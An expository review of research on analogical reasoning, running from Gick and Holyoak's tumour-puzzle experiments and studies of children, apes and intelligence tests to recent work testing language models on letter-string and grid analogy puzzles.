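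### Taking away the hint

In all these experiments, Gick and Holyoak had told people to use the story. They then asked 27 students to memorise three stories, with the general's in the middle, for what looked like a test of memory. After a short break, the students received the tumour puzzle. Twelve also read a hint that one of the earlier stories might help, and 11 of them found the converging-rays solution. Three of the 15 who got no hint found it too. Two of those three gave incomplete answers and said they had not considered using the stories, so perhaps only one of the 15 noticed the analogy.

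The students who got no hint still remembered the story. Gick and Holyoak divided it into 43 small pieces of information, and both groups had recalled about 33 of them.

More people noticed the analogy when the general's story was the only one they had memorised, but still only 41 percent. Another group worked on the tumour puzzle for ten minutes, stopped to memorise the story, and then went back to the puzzle. Even with the problem fresh in mind, only 35 percent used the story's solution before the hint. Across these two groups, the share who had solved the puzzle rose from 43 percent before the hint to 76 percent after it.

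In Holyoak's later summary, about 10 percent of people typically solved the problem with no story, 20 percent with the story, and 75 percent with the story and a hint. Bauernschmidt repeated the 1980 experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that the hint made a significant difference.

The gap between 20 and 75 percent reflects two separate stages in Gentner's account, since most people can map the general's army onto the doctor's rays, but most do not think of the general's story without a hint. Gick and Holyoak suspected that people who memorise a story's wording remember it in too much detail to match it to other problems. They also noted that students with the hint could have tried each of the three stories in turn, which nobody could do with a lifetime of memories.

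The hint therefore helps more than it appears to, because it tells people where to look. A more general suggestion may not help at all. In *Spontaneous and Voluntary Analogical Retrieval During Problem-Solving and Hypothesis Generation*, Trench, Rivas and colleagues prompted people who were solving a problem to search their memories for analogous situations. People were no more likely to recall a useful case with the prompt than without it.

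### Why the general doesn't come to mind

A likely reason people miss the analogy is that a story about a general doesn't resemble a medical problem. In a 1987 study described by Holyoak, Mark Keane gave people a story to read one to three days before the tumour puzzle. Of those who read about a surgeon treating a brain tumour, 88 percent recalled the story, compared with 12 percent of those who read about the general. Once Keane reminded them of the story, about 86 percent of each group solved the puzzle. The different setting had made the story much harder to recall but no harder to use.

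A result from a single puzzle might be a fluke, so *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) used many stories, including the one about Karla the hawk that SME also processed. Thirty students read 32 stories. About a week later, they read 18 new ones and wrote down any old story that came to mind. Every new story shared some events with an old one. Some also had similar characters but a different chain of causes, such as one in which an eagle gives away her feathers and is shot anyway. Others had the same chain of causes but different characters, such as one about a small country that sells its computers.

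The students recalled 78 percent of the old stories when the new story had similar characters and 44 percent when it had the same chain of causes. They then rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well conclusions from one story would hold in the other. Pairs with the same chain of causes averaged 4.4, and pairs with similar characters averaged 2.8. So the students most easily recalled the stories they considered poor guides. In a further experiment, people choosing between possible matches could tell them apart by their relational structure, which rules out the explanation that they had never stored that structure.

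Surface similarity can also mislead people into using the wrong method. Brian Ross taught students principles of probability through short stories, such as one about a drunk and his keys. Compared with a new storyline, a familiar one made a test problem easier if the problem needed the principle taught with that story, and harder if it needed a different principle.

Shared structure also helps recall. In the experiment with the 32 stories, students recalled only 25 percent of the old stories when nothing but individual events matched, so a shared chain of causes did help. Wharton, Holyoak and Lange (1996) tested whether memory responds to remote analogies at all, and their experiments suggest that it does when several memories compete. In one of their stories, someone fails to get into an elite college and decides it wasn't worth attending. Participants later read about a unicorn that gives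 up on crossing a river and reaches a similar conclusion about the far bank. An analogous story came to mind no more often than a related story with a different theme when participants had read only one of the two, but it came to mind more often when they had read both, even a week later. Holyoak thinks everyday remindings usually involve this sort of competition, in which case simpler experiments understate the effect of structure.

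### Is the laboratory to blame?

Some evidence supports Hofstadter and Sander's complaint that such experiments are unnatural. The psychologists Isabelle Blanchette and Kevin Dunbar, who made the same objection, found that people produced many more analogies when they had to make a persuasive argument than when they had to retrieve an experimenter's materials.

Gentner explains that people who produce their own analogies may invent a parallel to suit the argument instead of remembering one. Someone who compares a budget deficit to a household that lives on credit cards may not be recalling any particular household. Trench and Minervino's film study avoided this problem because the participants had seen the films in ordinary life and the researchers could recognise those films in an answer. Even so, only 30 percent used the film when the new situation did not look like the scene.

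This answers the objection fairly well. Thirty percent is in the same range as the 20 to 41 percent who used the general's story without a hint, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison. The participants also knew they were supposed to use an analogy, which people with a real problem usually don't.

Goldwater et al. (2021) point out that the laboratory results conflict with the history of science, in which many distant analogies led to discoveries. The experiments leave out the important effect of time. A participant has a few minutes with somebody else's puzzle, whereas a scientist may think about the same problem for years and come across thousands of possible sources of analogies. The historical record also consists mostly of analogies that worked. Distant analogies could therefore contribute a great deal to science even if the chance of noticing one on a given day is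 very small.

### Two stories are better than one

In their second set of experiments, reported in *Schema induction and analogical transfer* (1983), Gick and Holyoak tried to get people to extract the principle from the story of the general. They asked some participants to summarise the story and gave others a statement of the principle. Neither helped much, and a diagram of converging arrows did no better. Of the people who saw only the diagram, 7 percent solved the tumour puzzle without a hint and 60 percent did after one.

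A second story did help. In it, a fire chief puts out a blaze by having a ring of people throw buckets of water at the same moment. Gick and Holyoak asked participants to write down how the two stories were alike, and those who described the shared structure best were the most likely to solve the puzzle. The schema was roughly that many small forces can converge on a target at once when a single large force cannot be used. It leaves out the soldiers and buckets, so it has fewer details that differ from the problem of a doctor with a ray machine.

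In *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) tested whether comparing two stories helps more than just reading both. They gave both stories to two groups of 19 students and asked only one group to compare them. Without a hint, 47 percent of the students who compared the stories solved the puzzle, against 16 percent of those who did not. After a hint, the totals were 68 and 74 percent. Comparing the stories made students much more likely to notice that they were relevant, but no better at using them after the hint.

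The benefit of comparing the stories was easily lost. When the students spent half an hour on a questionnaire for an unrelated study before seeing the puzzle, only 11 percent of those who had compared the stories solved it without a hint, about the rate expected of people who had read no story. After a week, the rate was 7 percent. Because most of the drop occurred within half an hour, Catrambone and Holyoak attribute it more to the change of context than to the passage of time.

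The students struggled partly because they often compared the wrong things. Many wrote that both stories had a hero who saved the day, which is true but doesn't help solve the tumour puzzle. Catrambone and Holyoak therefore asked pointed questions, such as why the soldiers had to arrive at the same time, and added a third problem of the same type. They also reworded the tumour puzzle to mention rays reaching the tumour "all at once". Without a hint, 18 percent of students solved the puzzle with the new questions and the old wording, compared with 53 percent with the new questions and the new wording.

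In the last experiment, 23 students answered the pointed questions about three cases and came back a week later. They worked on something else for 15 minutes and then got the reworded puzzle, which 74 percent solved without a hint, compared with 7 percent before. The group was small, though, and Catrambone and Holyoak could not separate the effect of the questions from that of the third case. The students had also, in effect, been taught about convergence problems by then. The result is encouraging for teachers, but it doesn't show that people notice distant similarities without such teaching.

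Comparison also works outside puzzles about tumours. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) describe it as the best-established way to promote transfer based on relations. Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003), in *Learning and Transfer*, found that it helped novices learn negotiation strategies. Gentner also cites Alfieri and colleagues' 2013 meta-analysis of learning from case comparisons, and a study in which middle-school students learned more algebra by comparing worked examples. The algebra result may not show far transfer, because algebra problems tend to look alike.

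### Experts and their vocabulary

According to Gentner, as people gain expertise in a subject, they get better at recalling cases that share only relations with the current one. She suggests that experts have schemas for their field and that its technical terms help them form and keep these schemas. "Positive feedback" is one such term. Someone who knows it can connect a squealing microphone with a run on a bank, because in both an effect strengthens its own cause.

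Laura Novick gave mathematicians of different skill levels a set of problems that included both useful analogies and problems that were only superficially similar. Experts and novices alike often thought of a superficially similar problem first, but the experts rejected it sooner. Experts may therefore appear to remember analogies better partly because they are better at judging which ones to abandon.

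### Can something so rare be the core of intelligence?

If people seldom manage far transfer without help, it cannot be the basis of most everyday thinking. One reply is that everyday intelligence consists mostly of near transfer. Someone who finds a second drip under the sink remembers the first, and the same repair will probably work. Gentner notes that in ordinary life things that look alike often share relations too, so a memory that favours surface likeness will often retrieve a useful case. She also holds that the same process of comparison handles near and far cases. But near transfer is the hardest kind to distinguish from categorisation, so if everyday intelligence depends mostly on it, the core claim again becomes difficult to test.

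People don't usually have to find distant sources on their own. When a physics teacher says that current is like water in a pipe, the class only has to do the mapping. Most people can do that, as the students who were given a hint showed. One person's rare discovery can reach millions this way, and a word or schema preserves it for people who never hear the original comparison. This is close to Gentner's position that analogy and language strengthen each other. It also fits the modest claim in Holyoak, Ichien and Lu's *Analogy and the Generation of Ideas* that the ability to complete an analogy is part of *one* process that contributes to human creativity.

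On that view, though, solving a problem by analogy also depends on whatever supplies the sources. The students who solved the tumour puzzle after a hint did the mapping themselves, but Gick and Holyoak had chosen the story, given it to them beforehand and told them when to use it.

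## Does skill at analogy explain why some people, and some species, are more intelligent?

If general intelligence consists mainly of abstraction and analogy, people who are good at analogies should also do well at most other mental tasks. Psychologists have known for about a century that they do, but still disagree about why.

### Analogies and the *g* factor

People who score well on one kind of mental test tend to score well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than average to be good at arithmetic. The psychologist Charles Spearman explained this pattern with a general factor, *g*, a single score that captures what a person's results on many tests have in common. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, *g* typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in intelligence test scores. It also predicts school results,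 income and how long people live.

Spearman thought intelligence was largely a matter of grasping relations. One of his "fundamental laws" concerned the "eduction of relations", which *Relational thinking and relational reasoning* explains as the power to bring relations to mind. He had good evidence for his view. Holyoak notes that Spearman reviewed several studies in which *g* correlated highly with skill at problems such as "hand is to finger as foot is to what?"

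Spearman's student John Raven designed a test of this kind without words, Raven's Progressive Matrices (1938). Each item is a grid of patterns, usually three by three, with the bottom-right one missing. For example, the top row might have one, two and three circles, the middle row one, two and three squares, and the bottom row one triangle, two triangles and a gap. The test-taker has to pick three triangles from a set of options. Harder items combine several rules or use logical ones, such as keeping only the lines that appear in one of the first two patterns but not in both. In the advanced version, the share of people who answer correctly falls from 90 percent on the easiest items to 10 percent on the hardest (Chuderski, 2022, *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations*).

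Raven's test is an especially pure measure of *g*. Another of Spearman's students, Raymond Cattell, divided *g* into *fluid intelligence*, which is reasoning about new material, and *crystallised intelligence*, which draws on what a person has learned. Raven's test and most analogy tests mainly measure fluid intelligence.

In 1984, the educational psychologist Richard Snow and two colleagues published a map of mental tests, on which two tests are close together if people's scores on them correlate strongly. Raven's test is at the centre, with numerical, verbal and geometric analogies clustered around it. In *Analogy and the Roots of Creative Intelligence*, an interview in The MIT Press Reader, Holyoak says that some of the strongest correlations among ability tests involve analogies.

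In a more recent study, *Various sources of distraction during analogical reasoning*, Kucwaj, Ociepka and Chuderski (2022) gave 210 adults Raven's test and three tests of analogy. A correlation of 0 means that two sets of scores have no linear relationship, and 1 means that one predicts the other perfectly.

- Analogies between geometric shapes correlated with Raven's test at 0.74.
- Analogies between pictures of everyday things correlated at 0.56. In one, a puddle is to a rain boot as a hot pot is to an oven mitt, and the wrong answers include a gas burner and a rubber glove.
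- The third test used pairs of scenes with misleading lookalikes. In one scene an elderly man is teaching students, and in the other a young man is helping an elderly woman along. The teacher corresponds to the young man, because both are leading someone. The tendency to choose the lookalike correlated with errors on Raven's test at 0.43.

The correlations get weaker as the tests look less like Raven's. A Raven's item is itself very close to a geometric analogy, so the figure of 0.74 comes near to comparing analogy with analogy. The scenes are probably the most like analogies in ordinary life, and they have the weakest correlation. The two tests with everyday content correlated with each other at only 0.38, which suggests that skill at analogy isn't a single skill. (The test with the oven mitt was also easy. People got only about 10 percent of it wrong, which left little room for differences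 between them to show.)

### Working memory and other explanations

The core claim predicts these correlations, but they don't show that skill at analogy *causes* people to do well at other things, since something else could cause both.

There may also be no single cause. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* tested 566 people aged 14 to 25 twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who began with larger vocabularies improved more at matrix problems, and vice versa. If abilities strengthen one another like this, scores on all the tests will come to correlate even if no single ability is the core of the rest. This fits Gentner's view, that language and analogy strengthen each other, better than it fits Hofstadter's.

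The most serious rival explanation is *working memory*, the small store in which people hold and use information for a few seconds, such as a phone number they are about to dial. Someone comparing water in a pipe with heat in a bar has to keep track of the beaker, the vial, the coffee and the ice cube, and which corresponds to which. A person who loses track of these will fail at the analogy, and will also struggle with mental arithmetic and long sentences. Analogy tests might then correlate with other mental tests only because they rely so heavily on working memory.

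Chuderski reports that working memory is the strongest known predictor of fluid intelligence, accounting for between half and three-quarters of the variation in one analysis. He suspects such figures are too high. In one of his own studies, the correlation between the two fell from 0.94 to 0.74 when he took account of age, motivation, anxiety and openness to experience. Time limits also inflate the correlation. Working memory accounted for all the variation in intelligence test scores when people had to rush, but only 36 percent when they had almost unlimited time.

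Experiments can give more direct evidence of cause. *Is the Link from Working Memory to Analogy Causal?* (Richey, Phillips and colleagues, 2014) describes a study in which people compared pictures while a second task occupied their working memory. They matched things by role less often and by appearance more often. But a second task may just distract people, so Richey and colleagues tried to increase working memory instead. Over ten sessions, 25 people practised remembering letters and positions on a grid. By the end they could recall about six positions in order, up from three. Their scores on verbal analogies went from 55 to 54 percent, and they scored 77 percent on a picture test, compared with 76 percent for people without the training.

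This seems to count against the working memory explanation, but the training may not have increased working memory much. On a standard test of repeating digits, the trained group improved by half a digit and the untrained group by about a third of a digit. The experiment was also small. Richey and colleagues suggest that working memory might help only indirectly, by letting people acquire more knowledge over a lifetime, or that people need time to learn to use a larger working memory.

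Chuderski made a reasoning test simpler and simpler to see when it would stop predicting fluid intelligence. He began with puzzles such as "A > B, C < B, C > D. Is D smaller than A?" Scores correlated with fluid intelligence at 0.55. He then removed the reasoning, so that people only had to recognise whether they had seen "A > B" or "A < B", and the correlation was 0.58. It disappeared only when people matched pairs of letters with no sign between them, such as AB and BA. Discovering the rules of a test doesn't seem to matter much either. When other researchers taught people the rules of Raven's test beforehand, its correlation with working memory stayed the same or increased.

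Chuderski's working hypothesis is that fluid intelligence may amount to keeping the important relations in mind without mixing up which thing plays which role. If so, Spearman was right about relations, but this doesn't establish that abstraction and analogy are the core of general intelligence, because arithmetic and grammar also depend on holding relations in mind. Skill at recognising "A > B" predicts intelligence about as well as the full puzzle does, although it involves no source, no target and hardly any abstraction. Holding relations in mind may not be enough to explain even performance on the tests, since Li and Birney (2026), in *Relational Integration and Attentional Control Are Crucial to Fluid Intelligence*, argue that combining relations matters only together with control of attention.

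Test scores also have a limitation that better statistics cannot fix. They measure how people differ, and an ability that everyone has to much the same degree cannot explain those differences, however essential it is. Nearly all adults can follow a simple analogy, so to find out what difference this ability makes, it helps to study minds that do not yet have it or may never have it.

### How children come to match relations

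Preschool children asked "duck is to duckling as tiger is to what?" tend to choose another duckling instead of a tiger cub (Christie, Gentner and colleagues, 2016, *Sensitivity To Relational Similarity And Object Similarity In Apes And Children*). Older children choose the cub. Psychologists call this change from matching objects to matching relations the *relational shift*.

Followers of the psychologist Jean Piaget thought that analogy appeared late in childhood. Gentner cites later experiments in which toddlers, and even infants of 10 and 13 months, showed the beginnings of it. Holyoak puts the start at about age three. He and his students told children about a genie who rolled his magic carpet into a tube to move jewels from one bottle to another. The children then had to move some balls to a bowl beyond their reach, with objects that included a large sheet of paper. One four-year-old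 thought of rolling up the paper without a hint, and nearly all the 10- to 12-year-olds managed it with or without one.

The dates differ partly because the two researchers count different things as analogy. Holyoak thinks infants share "Early Systems" with other animals, and that these approximate relational thinking in specific areas such as cause and effect. He counts thinking as analogy only if it uses a "Late System", which handles relations of any kind.

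Researchers also disagree about what causes the shift. Gentner thinks young children mainly lack knowledge, since a child who doesn't understand a relation cannot match it. Lindsey Richland and her colleagues put more weight on inhibition, the ability to hold back a tempting response. A child might know that a cub is a young tiger and still be unable to resist choosing the duckling.

There is evidence that both inhibition and knowledge matter. Kucwaj and colleagues mention that children who do badly on tests of inhibition are also more easily misled in analogies. Adults have all the knowledge they need, yet in the test with the paired scenes they made errors on 33 percent of items with a misleading lookalike, compared with 15 percent of items without one. Learning a word for the shared pattern helped the four-year-olds in Kotovsky and Gentner's study, which suggests that knowledge matters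 too, because a new word doesn't improve a child's inhibition.

Some children may also misunderstand the task. In another study that Kucwaj and colleagues describe, young children looked mainly for something that went with the third picture (the tiger, in the example above) and paid little attention to the first two. Researchers could reduce this by directing the children's attention to the first pair at the start. So part of the shift may come from learning what an analogy question requires.

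Experiments with children can test whether comparison causes learning, which correlations between test scores cannot do. If researchers have children make more comparisons and the children then learn more, comparison is probably the cause. Gentner reports that third-graders understood day and night better when someone guided them through comparisons and pointed out what corresponded to what. This is good evidence that analogy helps people learn unfamiliar subjects, as the core claim requires, but it doesn't show that analogy helps more than anything else does.

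### Rats, pigeons and a chimpanzee called Sarah

Many animals respond to relations. In a 1954 experiment described in *Mental Leaps* (Holyoak and Thagard, 1995), rats faced two grey cards, one above the other. They got food for jumping right if the top card was lighter and left if it was darker. During training, the bottom card was always the same middle grey, so a rat could have learned to go right for light grey and left for dark grey. The experimenters then put the middle grey on top and the light grey below. The top card was now the darker one, so a rat following the relation would jump left, while a rat following the shades would jump right. On tests like this, the rats followed the relation 74 percent of the time.

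Pigeons can learn to tell whether two things are the same. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* describes pigeons that learned to peck at a second photograph if it matched the first, and at a white square if it did not. They also did very well with photographs they had never seen.

The *relational match-to-sample test* is harder. In one trial, the animal sees a sample pair of two apples and chooses between two hammers and a shoe with a flower. The right choice is the hammers, because they are the same as each other, as the apples are. If the sample is a bottle and a bell, the right choice is the shoe and the flower. Neither choice contains an object from the sample, so the animal has to notice that the relation in one pair also holds in the other, which is about the simplest analogy possible.

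The first animal to pass was Sarah, a chimpanzee who spent 19 of her first 20 years in the laboratory of the psychologist David Premack. In lessons five days a week, she learned to arrange plastic tokens into statements such as "apple is red". One of her tokens meant "same". She solved the matching problems without any special reward, including those where each of the matching pairs contained two different items.

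More species have passed relational matching tests since 1995, when Holyoak and Thagard could write that only humans and chimpanzees had. In *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks*, Truppa, Piano Mortari and colleagues (2011) trained five capuchins and found the first evidence of relational matching in a monkey from the Americas. *Spontaneous relational and object similarity in wild bumblebees* lists primates, birds and bees among the animals that have recognised relational similarity in matching tests.

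The bumblebee paper also explains why such results may be misleading. The tests take a great deal of training, and an animal with no idea of sameness might pass them by responding to how varied each picture looks. Two apples look uniform, as do two hammers, while a shoe and a flower look mixed, so the animal could match the apples with the hammers on that basis alone.

Tasks with hidden food avoid this problem. In *Great apes' strategies to map spatial relations* (Hribar, Haun and Call, 2011), an ape watches someone hide a reward in one of three cups, then searches a second set, where a reward is in the same relative position, such as on the left. *Great apes' capacities to recognize relational similarity* (Haun and Call, 2009) used a similar task to compare children with other great apes. Gorillas, orangutans and three-year-old children succeeded only when something physical, such as a tube,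 connected the matching containers. Chimpanzees, bonobos and four-year-old children succeeded when the connection was only visual. Chimpanzees and bonobos are our closest living relatives, so the ability may be older than our species.

Preschool children are too interested in objects, but a similar fixation doesn't explain why other apes are worse than they are at using relations. Christie and colleagues tested chimpanzees, bonobos and three-year-olds. Without any tempting lookalikes, all of them used the relations, although the children did so more. When the researchers added lookalikes, only the children responded strongly to them. The apes were therefore *less* distracted by objects than the children and still worse at relations. Weak inhibition may still explain why three-year-olds do worse than adults.

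### Was Darwin mistaken?

Charles Darwin held that human and animal minds differ in degree, not in kind. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue in *Darwin's mistake* that he was wrong. They accept that humans and other animals are biologically continuous, and an animal can clearly respond to a relation it perceives, as the rats did. But they think other animals can't reason systematically about higher-order relations. They compare this ability to a *physical symbol system*, which combines symbols by rules, so that anyone who can represent "the dog chased the cat" can also represent "the cat chased the dog". People come much closer to such a system than any other animal. Penn and colleagues also argue that the gap is too deep for language or culture alone to explain.

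If they are right, a form of analogy is what sets human minds apart, and this would be the strongest support that research on animals could give the core claim. Several researchers replied in the same journal.

Suddendorf (2008), in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies*, argues that the gap between human and animal minds looks so wide because our closest relatives, the other hominids, are extinct. If we could test living Neanderthals, we might find a series of small steps instead of a gap. He also thinks it premature to attribute the difference to a single trait. Holyoak himself now proposes a "trinity" of relational thinking, language and understanding other minds, and says that each depends on different pathways in the brain. This seems closer to Suddendorf's position than to the one in *Darwin's mistake*.

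Wasserman (2008) argues in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* that nobody yet knows what experiences prepare children for relational thought, and that animals given the same experiences might get further. Lupyan asks in *Taking symbols for granted?* whether external symbol systems, such as words and written signs, produce the gap between human and animal minds.

Holyoak attributes the successes of chimpanzees, dogs, dolphins and ravens to their Early Systems, each adapted to a limited area. He may be right, but the same explanation could be used to dismiss any result. To test it, researchers would need tasks for which evolution could not have prepared the animal. Finding food by its position is not such a task, but matching apples to hammers, which Sarah could do, seems closer to one.

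Sarah's token also seems to have mattered. According to Gentner, chimpanzees and young children both do better on the relational match-to-sample test once they have mastered symbols for "same" and "different". This is probably because they can label two apples "same" and two hammers "same", and then only have to match the labels. Without the symbols, they have to keep one relation in mind while they work out the next. Chuderski thinks this kind of task separates high scorers from low scorers on intelligence tests.

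This counts against the view that the gap lies in a capacity for higher-order relations that is independent of language. A chimpanzee that fails the test and then passes it after learning a symbol must already have had most of what the test requires. The capuchins passed after training with pictures, so a symbol may not be necessary. Penn and colleagues can reply that a symbol only helps an animal that can learn it, and that passing one test after years of lessons falls far short of a child's use of "same" for toys, feelings and days of the week. But children have help too, because they learn the word "same" from other people, as Sarah learned her token for it.

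## Do language models reason by analogy, and how?

A language model learns almost entirely from text, more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and that text includes worked analogies, intelligence tests and papers about both. So when a model completes an analogy, it may have matched one situation to another, or its training text may have contained a very similar puzzle. Researchers have argued since 2022 about which explanation is right, mostly over the kind of letter puzzle that Hofstadter and Mitchell used for Copycat.

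### GPT-3 against the students

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) tested OpenAI's language model GPT-3 on several kinds of analogy without first training it on them. GPT-3 was not designed to make analogies, unlike ACME, which Holyoak had helped to design.

One of the tests, the *Digit Matrices*, was new. It is a plain-text version of Raven's test, with numbers in place of shapes. In an easy problem, the first row is 2 3 4, the second is 3 4 5, and the third is 4 5 followed by a gap, where the answer is 6. Harder problems combine up to three rules or use logical rules. Forty students at the University of California, Los Angeles, took the same test. GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.9 times theirs when it had to produce the answer and 6.3 times theirs when it could choose from a list, though the best student got everything right.

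The letter problems were similar to Copycat's. If a b c d becomes a b c e, most people say i j k l becomes i j k m. Some problems also required applying the rule to a different kind of item, for instance going from single letters to doubled ones, or from letters to words. If a b c becomes a b d, then "cold, cool, warm" should become "cold, cool, hot". GPT-3 again did better than the average of 57 students, and it tended to do worse on the same kinds of problem as they did (the correlation was 0.7). People did better than GPT-3 at judging stories like the one about Karla the hawk.

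Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to solve new analogy problems. The weak point was whether all the problems were new to GPT-3. They had created the Digit Matrices themselves, but letter puzzles had been on the web for years and may have been in its training data.

### Scrambling the alphabet

A *counterfactual task* is a familiar task with a changed convention, so that memorised answers fail. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) introduced the term for tests of language models. A model should do about as well after the change if it has learned a general procedure, and worse if what it learned is tied to the usual convention. GPT-4 and the other models in that study did worse on the altered tasks but still beat chance on most of them, which suggests that what they had learned was partly general and partly tied to the usual conventions.

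Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, applied the idea to the letter puzzles. They told GPT-3 to use a scrambled alphabet, which runs as follows in groups of five:

xylkw bfztn jrqah vgmuo pdics e

In one problem with this alphabet, q a h v becomes q a h m, and the question is what k w b f becomes. Only the last letter changes, from v, the 16th letter, to m, the 18th, so the rule is to move the last letter forward two places. The letter f is 7th, and two places after it is t, so the answer is k w b t. The ordinary alphabet doesn't help, because m comes nine places before v in it, and no letter comes nine places before f.

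GPT-3 got fewer than 10 percent right on four of the six kinds of problem when the alphabet was scrambled and the steps were two places long. It still did well at removing a repeated letter and at putting letters in order, which only involve letters already in the problem. The 121 students who tried the same problems did well throughout. Hodel and West took this as a sign that GPT-3 had relied on its training text.

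They cautioned, though, that people outscoring GPT-3 does not show that it cannot reason by analogy. Adults would also outscore children on these puzzles, and nobody would conclude that children cannot. They considered GPT-3's drop from its own earlier score the important result.

In a larger study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Martha Lewis and Copycat's co-designer, Melanie Mitchell, moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced letters with symbols. On the simplest problems, averaged over all these alphabets, people answered 75 percent correctly, compared with 49 percent for GPT-3, 45 percent for GPT-4 and 35 percent for GPT-3.5. People did about as well with a strange alphabet as with the normal one, but the models got worse, especially with symbols. When the problems also needed a leap, people's accuracy fell to 36 percent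 and GPT-4's to 27 percent, so much of the human advantage was on easy problems.

Lewis and Mitchell also made a small change to the Digit Matrices, moving the gap from the bottom right corner to a random place. People's accuracy rose from 72 to 77 percent, while GPT-4's fell from 81 to 48 percent. Replacing the digits with symbols, which looks like the bigger change, hardly affected either.

The order of the answers also mattered. In the original story data, GPT-4 picked the right answer 16 out of 18 times when it came first and 11 out of 18 times when it came second.

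### Was counting the problem?

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that a scrambled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. The solver has to count along a list to find that v is the 16th letter, and language models were bad at counting. A model could therefore understand the analogy and still give the wrong answer because it miscounted.

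So they repeated the test with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs, though nobody told it to use them for this. It typically wrote code to look up each letter's position, worked out the rule from the positions, and used more code to find the answer. It solved 40 of 60 problems with steps of one place and 30 of 60 with steps of two, about as well as people did and much better than GPT-4 without code.

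On problems where GPT-4 had to extend a sequence by a step of two, it got nine out of ten wrong, because it assumed a step of one instead of running code on the example. Some of its other answers were marked wrong but followed a different valid rule. In one puzzle, x k l y w becomes x y l k w, and the question is what h r q a j becomes. The official rule is to sort the letters into alphabetical order, which gives j r q a h. Swapping the second and fourth letters fits the example just as well and gives h a q r j. Of GPT-4's 50 mistakes, 46 percent followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39 percent of people's mistakes in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

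Hodel and West's problems were online before the training cutoff for this version of GPT-4, so its training data might have included them. Webb and colleagues therefore made up another alphabet, and GPT-4 did almost exactly as well with it.

This is a good reply to Hodel and West, because the code only looked up positions, while GPT-4 itself had to work out which positions to look up and what they had in common. It is a weaker reply to Lewis and Mitchell. They found that the models could usually give the next or previous letter in each altered alphabet, and the simplest problems need little other counting. The gap in the matrix involves no counting. GPT-4 located the gap correctly in all nine tests, yet its score still fell by 33 points when the gap moved. Perhaps a network that has learned to predict what comes next is better at finishing a pattern than at filling a gap in one, but people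 who can do the first can nearly always do the second.

### Five newer models

All of this is now history as far as the best models are concerned. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five recent models 600 problems at each step size, using Hodel and West's alphabet. These are the percentages they got right:

| Model | Steps of one | Steps of two |
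|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high effort) | 99.17 | 97.33 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50 | 85.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67 | 76.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33 | 62.67 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67 | 29.50 |

In the earlier study by Webb and colleagues, 97 paid volunteers scored 51.5 percent on problems with steps of two. They had at most ten minutes for six problems, so that score isn't the best that people can do.

The effort setting controls how much reasoning GPT-5.4 does before it answers. At low effort it still solved 89 percent of the problems with steps of one. Long and colleagues mention no code tool, so GPT-5.4 seems not to need one, unlike GPT-4.

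The table should be read with caution for two reasons. First, the alphabet and the problems have been public for years, so a model trained in 2026 may have seen them. Testing with a new alphabet would be an easy way to find out. Second, Long and colleagues counted only the official answer as correct. Their models did worst at repairing a sequence with one wrong letter, where Qwen scored 3 percent and GLM 7 percent with steps of two. In the earlier study, GPT-4 got all ten such problems wrong, but all ten answers followed a valid alternative rule. Some of GLM's failures may likewise come from reading the puzzle differently.

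The results matter because a machine that learned widely but couldn't make analogies would be evidence against the claim that abstraction and analogy are the core of general intelligence. GPT-4 looked a little like such a machine, since it could write essays and programs in many fields but failed puzzles in Lewis and Mitchell's tests that most people found easy. GPT-5.4 does not look like one, which removes a possible counterexample but doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is good at other things because it is good at analogies.

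### Melting ice on a grid

In a letter puzzle, the source and the target are side by side and look alike. But for the students in Gick and Holyoak's experiments, the hard part was thinking of a source. In *ARCANA*, Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) tried to test machines on that step.

ARCANA is a set of 200 coloured-grid puzzles in the ARC format. The solver sees a few grids before and after some change, works out what the change is, and applies it to a new grid. In ARCANA the change stands for something in the real world. In one puzzle, teal squares are ice, blue squares are cold water and red squares are hot water. Ice melts only where it touches hot water, both then turn into cold water, and the number of squares stays the same. The solver isn't told that the squares represent water and has to work that out.

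The most extreme puzzle is about Kepler's second law, under which a line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. A red square stands for the sun, green lines for two positions of the planet, and purple squares for the area between them. One person in six solved it. Chen and colleagues admit the puzzle is a little far-fetched.

Eighty students had one attempt at each puzzle. On average, 58 percent of their answers were exactly right, or 69 percent if small slips such as a stray square are allowed. At least two people solved 93.5 percent of the puzzles. The four models had 12 attempts at each puzzle, which counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. GPT-5.2 solved 48 percent exactly, Gemini 3 Pro 29 percent, Grok 4.1 Fast 19 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 7 percent. Because the models had more attempts, the real gap between people and these models was larger than the difference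 in scores.

However, the models are about a year old, and even GPT-5.4 is newer than the best of them. The scores are evidence of a gap in late 2025, but we can't tell from them whether today's strongest models still have it.

ARCANA probably measures a mixture of far analogy and ordinary rule-finding. When Chen and colleagues asked people what each puzzle reminded them of, those who named a suitable source were more likely to get the answer right (the correlation was 0.39). The models showed a similar pattern. On the pulley puzzles, Gemini always recognised a pulley and solved 67 percent, while GPT-5.2 never did and solved none. But an average category has only about six puzzles. People could also fill in the grid and the description in either order, so some may have noticed the resemblance only after solving the puzzle. And a solver can do even the Kepler puzzle by noticing that the number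 of purple squares stays the same, without thinking of planets.

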